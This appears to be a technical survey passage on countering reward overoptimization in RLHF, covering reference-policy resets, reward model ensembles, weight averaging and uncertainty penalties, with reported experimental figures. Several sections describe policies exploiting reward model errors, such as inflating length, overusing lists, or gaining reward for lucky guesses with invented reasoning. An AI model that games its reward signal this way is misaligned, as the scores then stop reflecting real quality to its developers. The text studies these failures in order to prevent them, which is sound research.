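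The second replacement limits the drift. Because the average starts every cycle at the initial model, that model's weights still contribute to it at the next reset. Suppose half of the average still comes from the initial model at the end of a cycle, and training moves the policy by one unit per cycle, always in the same direction. Each reset then cuts the policy's distance from the initial model by at least half, so no reset leaves the policy more than one unit away, however many cycles follow.

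"Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset" tests the method on a small translation benchmark, a sentiment task built from film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. It reports higher reward with less drift for the same number of training steps, and that the policy recovered quickly after each reset.

### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combine a moving reference with a return toward the start. (An earlier method from the same line of work averages reward models instead of policies.) One iteration of WARP has three stages:

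1. Train two or more copies of the policy by reinforcement learning, giving each the prompts in a different order. The KL penalty for each copy measures its distance from a moving average of its own weights, which typically moves 1% of the way toward the current weights at each step.
2. Merge the copies by spherical interpolation, layer by layer.
3. Move the merged model back toward the weights from which the iteration started, usually keeping 30% of the change.

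The result becomes the starting point for the next iteration.

Spherical interpolation works on the changes δ₁ and δ₂ that training made to the initial weights. If Ω is the angle between them, an equal merge is

merged = initial + (δ₁ + δ₂) · sin(Ω/2)/sin Ω

Ramé and colleagues found that the changes were close to perpendicular. At 90 degrees, spherical merging multiplies each change by 0.71, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average. If the two changes have equal length, the spherical merge keeps that length, while an ordinary average reduces it to 71%. In their experiments, spherical merging gave higher reward at a slightly higher KL divergence, and ordinary averaging mainly lowered the divergence.

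The first stage has the usual weakness of a moving reference, which is that it drifts away from the initial weights. With a 1% update at each step, those weights make up less than 1% of the average after 500 steps, and the runs lasted up to 9,000 steps. The third stage counteracts this drift by moving back toward the initial weights. After the last iteration, the developer can also interpolate between the original model and the final merge to choose how much total drift to accept.

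The experiments used Gemma 7B. With a fixed reference, proxy reward leveled off at about −0.62 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and at about −0.46 with a weight of 0.01. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. The moving-average reference gave a better frontier of reward against KL, and merging and interpolating improved it further. Merging up to five policies gave the best results.

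This frontier plots proxy reward, so it can't reveal overoptimization. The researchers had used their largest available reward model, so they had no larger one to serve as the gold model, and they acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only at low divergence. Side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, scored from −1.5 to 1.5, provide a more independent check. The moving reference alone scored 0.07, about the same as the released Gemma 7B 1.1 at 0.08. WARP scored 0.13 after one iteration, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. Its frontier of proxy reward kept improving after the third iteration, though by smaller amounts. Either mild overoptimization or an ordinary limit on what a model of that size can do would produce this pattern.

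WARP improved results on tests with known answers. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 66.8% after three iterations, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 7B 1.1. But it requires more training, since five iterations with two copies each take ten reinforcement learning runs.

### Restarting from dataset responses

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DR-PO, which keeps the original reference policy but changes where generation begins. After training a reward model in the usual way, DR-PO takes a response from a dataset, cuts it off at a random point, and has the current policy finish it. The reward model scores the result, a KL penalty discourages divergence from the reference policy, and PPO updates the current policy. This trains the policy on partial responses that it might rarely reach by itself.

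Their theoretical version replaces PPO with an update that has two KL penalties. One has weight λ and measures distance from the original model, and the other has weight 1/η and measures distance from the previous policy. Let Q be the estimated future reward of each next token, and let a = 1/(1 + ηλ). The update is

π_next ∝ π_ref^(1−a) · π_now^a · exp(aη · Q)

If Q stays the same, repeated updates converge to π_ref · exp(Q/λ), the optimum under the fixed penalty alone. With λ = 0, nothing limits how far the policy moves in total, and it drifts as in the repeated refreshes above.

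Chang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, DR-PO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. The guarantee assumes that the model classes contain the true reward and the needed value functions. It also depends on the largest probability ratio between the original model and any policy within a certain KL divergence of it. That ratio can be very large even when the divergence is small; it was 100,000 in the earlier heavy-tail example.

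In the main experiment, 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policies summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. The KL divergence is measured from the original fine-tuned model.

| Method | Win rate | Proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 31.6% | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.8 |

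DR-PO's proxy reward exceeded PPO's at most levels of KL divergence, and the win rate suggests that its summaries really were better. But the restarts used human-written summaries, so DR-PO had access to good partial responses that PPO didn't use in the same way. In a single run for each setting, the win rate was 60.7% without restarts, 66.5% when half of the responses started from the dataset, and 68.5% when all of them did. When the policies summarized news articles without further training, DR-PO won 12.0% of comparisons and PPO won 8.5%.

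### Reference resets in long runs

Refreshing the reference became more common in 2025, when developers began running reinforcement learning for much longer on reasoning tasks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, tries to solve this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer.

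*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes such a run. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to write out its reasoning. It trained for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions with checkable requirements. Programs computed the rewards, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one or counting the software tests that a solution passed. ProRL also used checkable rewards, so the success of these runs doesn't show that refreshing the reference policy is safe with a learned reward model.

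The NVIDIA team divided training into eight consecutive runs and refreshed the reference policy when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving. Validation scores became unstable and fell toward the end of the first run, then rose again after a refresh. Another refresh restored coding scores after a sharp drop. Overall, accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the validation questions came from the final benchmarks, which may have slightly inflated these results.

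The report doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference, because each reset also restarted the optimizer, and several coincided with other changes. The penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, but it used the K3 estimator, which can become very large for a single token. If the policy samples a token to which it gives probability 0.001 and the reference gives 0.5, K3 is about 493, while the log ratio is only −6.2. Resetting the reference may therefore have helped partly by removing such spikes.

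### Protection against a flawed reward

After the reference policy has been refreshed a few times, a KL penalty keeps the policy near its own recent outputs rather than near the reward model's training data. The penalty can still prevent sudden changes and stabilize training, but it no longer gives a reason to trust the reward model's score. A developer can restore that protection by keeping a second penalty on distance from the original model, as DR-PO does, or by pulling the weights back, as Elastic Reset and WARP do. Alternatively, collecting new comparisons on the policy's current outputs would bring the reward model's training data closer to the policy.

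Checkable rewards remove many of a reward model's errors, but Wang and colleagues point out that they also miss some flaws. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess followed by invented reasoning. In the third NVIDIA run, the policy began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team changed the reward to penalize unfinished responses.

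The NVIDIA team often refreshed the reference policy after validation scores had fallen, which makes sense if unstable optimization caused the drop. But with a learned reward model, a drop in independently judged quality may mean that the policy has begun to exploit the model's mistakes. Copying that policy into the reference would remove the penalty on those exploits, so the developer should first return to a checkpoint from before the decline.

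## Reward model ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble is meant to make a reward model's mistakes harder to exploit, whereas limiting how far the policy moves leaves those mistakes in place. A developer trains several reward models and combines their scores into one, hoping that when one model overrates a response, the others will not. All the models in the ensemble predict the same preferences, unlike separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

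### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.2, and all five give response B a score of 0.7. The combined score depends on the rule:

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.40 | 0.70 |

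Only the mean favors A. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the mean is not conservative, because a policy can raise it by exploiting a single faulty member. The minimum and the two penalized means are conservative, since disagreement lowers them. The median ignores a few extreme scores but doesn't fall just because the members disagree.

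The rules also differ in how many members must share an error before a policy can exploit it. Suppose j of k members overrate a response by the same amount a, and the members otherwise agree. The mean rises by ja/k, and the standard deviation is a√(j(k − j))/k, so the mean minus one standard deviation rises only if j is more than half of k. With five members, neither this score nor the median rises if only two members share the error, and the minimum does not rise even if four do. With a variance penalty of weight λ, the score can rise, but by at most j/(4λ(k − j)). For λ = 0.5, that limit is 0.125 if one of five members makes the error and 2 if four do.

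The minimum has a cost, however. A single member that underrates a good response is enough to keep the policy from learning it.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum or median of an ensemble's scores is therefore meaningless if this constant differs between members.

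For example, suppose one model scores two responses 1 and −1, and another scores them −0.5 and 0.5. The minimum score is −0.5 for the first response and −1 for the second, so the first wins. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores changes the minimums to −0.5 and 0.5, so the second response wins and the first model no longer affects the result. The variance also changes, from 0.56 for both responses to 33 for the first and 18 for the second, although neither model's preference has changed. The mean still ranks the responses as before, because the constant raises both means by the same amount.

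Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the training loss,

0.01 · (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. A reward model trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, has no free constant and doesn't need this term.

The ensemble members' scores should also have a similar spread. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each model's average score and divide by a scale factor, using data reserved for this purpose. They warn that one correction per model doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

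### Five seeds and a synthetic gold model

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in the main condition the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

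Most of the results come from proxies with 44 million parameters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, raising the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The improvement looks smaller prompt by prompt. With noisy labels, the ensembles' choices had a higher gold reward than a single model's on about 58% of prompts under each rule.

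With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and this larger penalty noticeably lowered the final gold reward. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with the small penalty, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping.

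In their PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean score, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty. This suggests that the policy was exploiting individual members' errors and that the penalty largely prevented it. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

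Picking the single ensemble member that did best on held-out data would not have avoided overoptimization. In one set of five reward models, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

### Different pretraining runs and human preferences

Ensemble members that differ only in the seed used for reward model training share the same pretrained network. To see how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they trained five reward models from each pretrained model, giving 25 per size. Two tasks used human preferences, for Reddit summaries and for helpful replies in a dialogue. The third used labels for whether a news summary is consistent with its article.

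The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. With the largest models, the average summary scored 0.67 before selection. After best-of-64, the selected summaries scored 2.88 under the model that chose them, 2.63 under models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 under models from other runs.

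Ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs usually did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. In best-of-64 on summaries, those chosen by the mean reward of five pretraining seeds beat the reference policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences. The next table gives the judge's average scores after reinforcement learning on summaries, as the KL weight falls from 0.03 to 0.01, with each ensemble using the mean of its members' rewards.

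| Size of each reward model | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

A drop in the score means that the weaker penalty allowed overoptimization. Pretraining diversity prevented the drop at 770 million parameters but only reduced it at 220 million. At 3 billion, the two kinds of ensemble scored about the same at these penalty weights.

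Eisenstein and colleagues found a more serious problem in the text itself when they looked for habits that policies had acquired in training. These policies were trained with ensembles of reward models that had different pretraining seeds, combined by the mean. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Training for factual consistency produced shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer opportunities for error.

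The ensemble didn't prevent these habits because its members rewarded them. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A stricter rule might still have limited the list habit, since only three of the five members produced it to a similar degree when a policy was trained against each one alone.

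### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. They disagree about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization, probably in large part because of the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which adds noise but doesn't teach the reward models to favor any particular kind of response. Much of the resulting error should differ between ensemble members, so combining them can reduce it. Human labels also contain consistent tendencies. In the Reddit data, for instance, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and every member could learn to exaggerate that preference.

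The studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and score the results, so learning a trait that this model overvalued would count as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their results with a larger T5 reward model and also with PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization than the T5 evaluation did.

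A stable gold reward doesn't guarantee good text, either. In one of Coste and colleagues' published samples, a PPO policy trained with the variance penalty writes an analogy for cloud computing that uses "quickly and easily" four times in one paragraph. Another sample places Seattle's airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive to the south.

The two studies also differ on which rule is best. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the conservative rules did slightly better only for small models on summaries. Reward model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter ensembles still did better with a conservative rule. After PPO, they beat single models on 63.1% of prompts with a variance penalty, but on only 56.2% with the mean. The heavy label noise in that study may have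 made conservative rules more useful.

### How much shared errors limit an ensemble

Suppose the errors of k reward models each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

Var(mean error) = σ² · (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

If the errors are independent, averaging five members cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.6 between errors, the variance falls to 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 of a single model's, so the standard deviation falls only to 0.82. Adding more members can't bring it below √0.6, or about 0.77. Five such members reduce the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would, and this equivalent number never exceeds about 1.7, however many members are added.

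Afrin and Shihab show why the members' scores can't reveal this problem. Write each member's error as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all members and uⱼ is specific to one. Then

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for a response. The common error c doesn't appear in the second line, so a penalty on disagreement has no effect on it. If all members give lists an extra point, their scores are the same whether lists really are one point better or the members share a bias. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human checks or a program that verifies answers.

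They also show that in best-of-n sampling, if the errors of the ensemble mean have light tails and variance v, the selected response is overrated by at most √(2v · log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from one member to five multiplies v by 0.68, which lowers the bound about as much as cutting the number of candidates from 64 to 17. The ensemble can therefore tolerate more optimization than a single model, but the bound still rises with n.

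In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share. In a second test, a 360-million-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, which were graded against exact answers. Selecting attempts by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than selecting by a single model did on average. The minimum score, an uncertainty penalty and weights based on the error covariances gave no statistically clear improvement over the mean. The test could have missed modest differences, because it had few problems and the model solved just 3% of them on a typical attempt.

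### Ensembles that share most of their weights

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory by freezing the original weight matrix W and learning a correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices. The ensemble's members can then share W, and each keeps only its own correction. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) and *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both use LoRA this way. Zhai and colleagues trained only 1.25% as many parameters as Llama2-7B has.

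Ordinary LoRA members were too similar for their disagreement to be a useful warning. Disagreement rose quickly as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy, but after that it hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones. To make the members more varied, the training objective stacks their A matrices and rewards a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of their squares). For example, if two members' A matrices have one row each, the ratio is 1 when both rows are (1, 0) and 1.41 when they are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

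With this change, disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved away. But when a 1.3-billion-parameter policy optimized the ensemble's mean on Reddit summaries, it still overoptimized considerably. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the decline in gold reward. The gold model in this test had also labeled the preference data, so the result has the same limitation as Coste and colleagues'. Zhai and colleagues also caution that the penalty can keep the policy from producing unusual but good responses. Estimating uncertainty from a single reward model would save more money.

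### Averaging the weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the final weights of several reward models instead of their scores, so scoring requires running only one model. The models start from the same pretrained network but differ in data order, learning rate and dropout during training. In some versions, they also start from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning run. *WARP* later applied a related idea to policies.

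Averaging weights approximates averaging scores when the members are close together. Let φ₀ be a nearby set of weights and g the gradient of the score there. For each member i,

score(φᵢ) ≈ score(φ₀) + g · (φᵢ − φ₀)

The right side is linear in φᵢ, so its average over the members equals its value at the average weights. The approximation gets worse as the members' weights get further apart. Suppose the score is w², where w is a single weight. Members with weights of 1.0 and 1.2 have an average score of 1.22, and the averaged weight gives 1.21. Members with weights of −1 and 1 both score 1, but the averaged weight gives 0. Networks trained from scratch can differ in a similar way, because they may learn the same features in different hidden units.

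Shared pretraining keeps the members' weights close enough for averaging to work. Ramé and colleagues checked that a model made by blending the weights of two reward models was at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of their accuracies. One can't usefully average models from different pretraining runs, so weight averaging excludes the pretraining diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

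Weight averaging discards the members' separate scores, so a developer can't take their minimum or penalize their disagreement. At best, the averaged model behaves like the mean of an ensemble, which isn't conservative. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights nevertheless reduces memorization of mislabeled pairs more than averaging scores does, because each run memorizes them differently and weight averaging weakens these differences while keeping what all the runs learned. By the same reasoning, it would also keep a bias that all the runs learned.

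On summarization, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the paper's preference oracle. Averaging up to ten reward models raised the peak of an independent control reward and delayed, but did not prevent, its collapse.

### Merging experts into one reward model

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the diversity within a single training run. They copy the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven. After training this network on preferences, they take a weighted average of the experts' parameters to get an ordinary reward model. In the main setting, the always-active expert has a weight of 0.75, and the others divide the remaining 0.25 in proportions learned from 1,000 preference pairs.

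In PPO runs with TinyLlama-1.1B, versions with four or six active experts generally reached a higher gold reward than four-member ensembles or a WARM average of three models, but the gold reward still fell after its peak. The gold model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so errors in those data could affect both. Some of the ordinary reward models were also very weak. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the ordinary TinyLlama model picked the preferred response 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

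With four active experts, gold reward reached a higher level earlier under the merged reward model than under the unmerged network, then stayed fairly stable. With six, gold reward under the merged model reached a higher peak but then declined, while under the unmerged network it generally kept rising until training ended.

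## Uncertainty penalties from a single reward model

Developers can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model by using its internal features to measure how closely a response resembles the responses in its training data. They need to keep only one model in memory, so they can use all the available memory for a larger model.

### Too little data or too much disagreement

A reward model can be uncertain about a preference because it has too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree (aleatoric uncertainty). If 60 of 100 labelers prefer a blunt answer to a polite one, the standard error of that share is about 4.9 percentage points. With 10,000 labelers, the standard error falls to about 0.49 points, but roughly 40% of them still prefer the polite answer.

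A penalty against overoptimization should be larger where comparison data are scarce, because there a policy can find high scores that no comparison supports. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for disagreement among labelers by turning a 60–40 split into a small reward difference of 0.41. Penalizing disagreement as well would push the policy away from contested answers even when the reward model estimates their average appeal precisely.

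### The last-layer estimate

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. That layer is linear, so the reward is φ·e(x, y), where e is the vector of final features and φ holds the weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining makes the features broadly reliable, whereas the weights depend entirely on the preference data and are therefore the main source of error.

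The training data enter through the matrix

M = λI + the sum of e·eᵀ over all chosen and rejected responses

where the small constant λ makes M invertible. Up to scaling, M is the covariance of the features, measured around zero. Let φ̂ be the trained weights and φ* the best possible ones. With a probability that depends on b, φ* lies in the ellipsoid

(φ* − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ* − φ̂) ≤ b²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error in the score:

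|e·φ* − e·φ̂| ≤ b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The square root is the length of the feature vector under the inverse covariance. It is small if the training responses often have features in the same direction. M doesn't contain the labels, so disagreement among labelers doesn't increase the square root. M⁻¹ only has to be computed once, and scoring a response with d features then takes about d² extra operations, far fewer than running the network.

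For example, suppose there are two features, M is diag(100, 4), and the penalty weight b is 2. Response A has features (0, 1), in the rare direction, and a score of 1.5. Response B has features (1, 0), in the common direction, and a score of 1.0. The penalty is 2 · √(1/4) = 1 for A and 2 · √(1/100) = 0.2 for B. This lowers A's score to 0.5 and B's to 0.8, so B now ranks above A. If the developer then collects enough data to raise the second diagonal entry of M from 4 to 16, A's penalty halves and A leads again, 1.0 to 0.8.

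The complete theorem adds a constant to the error bound to account for mistakes in the features, and its proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels when responses are compared. In a real network, though, the features may be much less reliable for some responses than for others, and the estimate doesn't reflect this difference.

### Penalizing the policy's average shift

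The simplest way to use the estimate is to subtract it from each response's reward, as in the example. Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which instead looks for the weights in the ellipsoid that are worst for the policy as a whole. Let g be the policy's average features minus the average features of a set of acceptable answers, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The policy's lead over those answers under the worst weights is

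φ̂·g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

This has the same form as the pessimistic value that Zhu and colleagues derived. AdvPO maximizes it together with the usual KL penalty. In practice, the program subtracts

b · eᵀ M⁻¹ g / √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

from the reward of each response. The deduction is largest for responses that lie far along the policy's average shift in a poorly covered direction. It is negative for responses on the opposite side, so their reward goes up.

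AdvPO's total deduction is never larger than the average of per-response penalties, because the length of an average vector can't exceed the average length of the vectors. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, and their features differ from those of the acceptable answers by (0, 1) and (0, −1). With the numbers above, per-response penalties deduct 1 from each. AdvPO deducts nothing, because any error in the second weight raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. If both responses differ by (0, 1), as they might when a policy exploits one quirk of the reward model, the errors don't cancel and AdvPO also deducts 1.

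Zhang and colleagues prove that this difference exists and present it as an advantage, since too much pessimism can prevent useful learning. Experiments are needed to test whether less pessimism gives a better policy, because that depends on how the reward model's actual errors behave.

### How AdvPO performed

The first experiments used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies and proxy reward models, with 13-billion-parameter gold models. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels at random and set the KL penalty to zero to provoke severe overoptimization. The gold reward rose and then fell under plain PPO, while under AdvPO it stayed high and the KL divergence stayed small.

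During the PPO runs, the last-layer uncertainty estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both datasets. Disagreement among an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap on Reddit summaries, and using five models didn't fix this. Also on summaries, the uncertainty from a Gaussian process using the same features as the last-layer estimate rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed.

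These results support using the estimate to rank responses or checkpoints by risk. They don't show that the margin is the right size, because the researchers didn't calculate b from a chosen probability. Instead, they tried four values of b² between 1 and 15 and picked the one that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest validation reward.

A second set of experiments used human preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people decided whenever its judgments conflicted or it called a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts.

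| Opponent | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75.0 to 18.0 |
| PPO with the same acceptable answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55.0 to 39.0 |
| Last-layer penalty per response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67.0 to 30.0 |
| Ensemble penalty, three 3B models | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77.0 to 20.0 |
| Ensemble penalty, five LoRA members | 65.5 to 19.0 | 84.0 to 16.0 |
| AdvPO without acceptable answers | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74.0 to 17.0 |

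Much of AdvPO's lead on summaries seems to come from the acceptable answers. Giving them to PPO as well cut the lead from 57 points to 16, with a standard error of about 10. The choice of checkpoints also favored AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which could be overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising.

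### Bayesian and probabilistic reward models

A Bayesian reward model replaces a single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. The Laplace approximation builds this distribution after ordinary training. It uses a normal distribution centered on the trained weights, which is narrow in directions where changing the weights would make the labels much less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it for the last layer. The covariance of the weights is the inverse of

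H = λI + the sum of p(1 − p) · u·uᵀ over all compared pairs

where u is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. A pair that the model considers a toss-up has a weight of 0.25, and one that it predicts with 99% confidence has a weight of about 0.01.

AdvPO's matrix M adds up the features of single responses, whereas H adds up differences within pairs. M can therefore overstate how well the comparisons cover a feature. Suppose half the prompts are in French, half are in English, and every response is in the language of its prompt. The language feature then looks well covered in M, because many responses are in French. But no pair compares a French response with an English one, so the effect of language on reward can't be estimated from the comparisons. The language difference is zero within every pair, so H shows no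 coverage of this feature.

*Bayesian reward models for LLM alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, so the uncertainty estimate covers the small corrections LoRA makes throughout the network as well as the last layer. The method needs only one training run, but it also requires curvature information for every adapted layer. The *Uncertainty-aware reward model* (URM, 2024) outputs a mean and a variance for each response. It learns to output a high variance where the labels are inconsistent, so the variance mainly measures disagreement between labels. Estimating the uncertainty caused by a lack of data requires a further step, such as comparing several URMs.

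*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds of uncertainty in one network, called BNRM. The reward is θ·Φ, where θ measures how strongly a response shows each of many factors and Φ gives each factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Both are random and non-negative. The randomness in θ represents ambiguity in the preferences, and that in Φ represents uncertainty about the model. The language model outputs the parameters of a Weibull distribution for θ, a flexible distribution over positive numbers. Training maximizes the probability of the labels minus a small KL penalty for moving the distributions of θ and Φ away from priors that favor values near zero. BNRM adds negligible overhead because the network gains only small output layers.

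With Gemma-2B-it and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on held-out pairs was 68.8% for an ordinary reward model, 69.9% for an ensemble and 74.2% for BNRM. On a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers, BNRM raised accuracy from 70.3% to 83.6%. The gain was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was already strong, from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests.

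Duan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO against BNRM. On difficult user prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model 49.9% of the time and the original 22.4%. Two human experts who compared 50 pairs also tended to prefer the trained model. The comparison shows that training helped, but an ordinary reward model might have helped as much.

Their benchmark results are harder to interpret. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, which more likely reflects a change in answer format than new knowledge. A second policy's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 72.5% to 60.7%.

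### Advantages whose sign could flip

In GRPO and similar algorithms, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group sampled for the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Ono and colleagues argue that the most harmful reward errors are those that give the advantage the wrong sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the reward model's last-layer weights would have to change to flip that sign.

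Let A be the advantage and D the distance between a response's features and the group's average features. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most εD, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

Δ = |A| / D

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the advantage's absolute value divided by its distance. This gives the advantage's worst value under any change of length ε. With ε = 0.2, an advantage of 1.0 at distance 2 becomes 0.6. An advantage of 0.4 at distance 4 becomes −0.4, so training makes that response less probable even though it scored above average.

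The program chooses ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, has its sign reversed. This happens even if the reward model is accurate on the whole batch. The method needs no reward model training data, so it works with a reward model from another developer. But without those data it can't distinguish a rare direction from a common one. If the group's average in the earlier two-feature example is zero in both features and reward, response A has Δ = 1.5 and response B has Δ = 1.0, so SignCert-PO treats the poorly supported response as more reliable.

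The next table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to the dataset's own answers. The baseline is Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation.

| Policy and task | Before training | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
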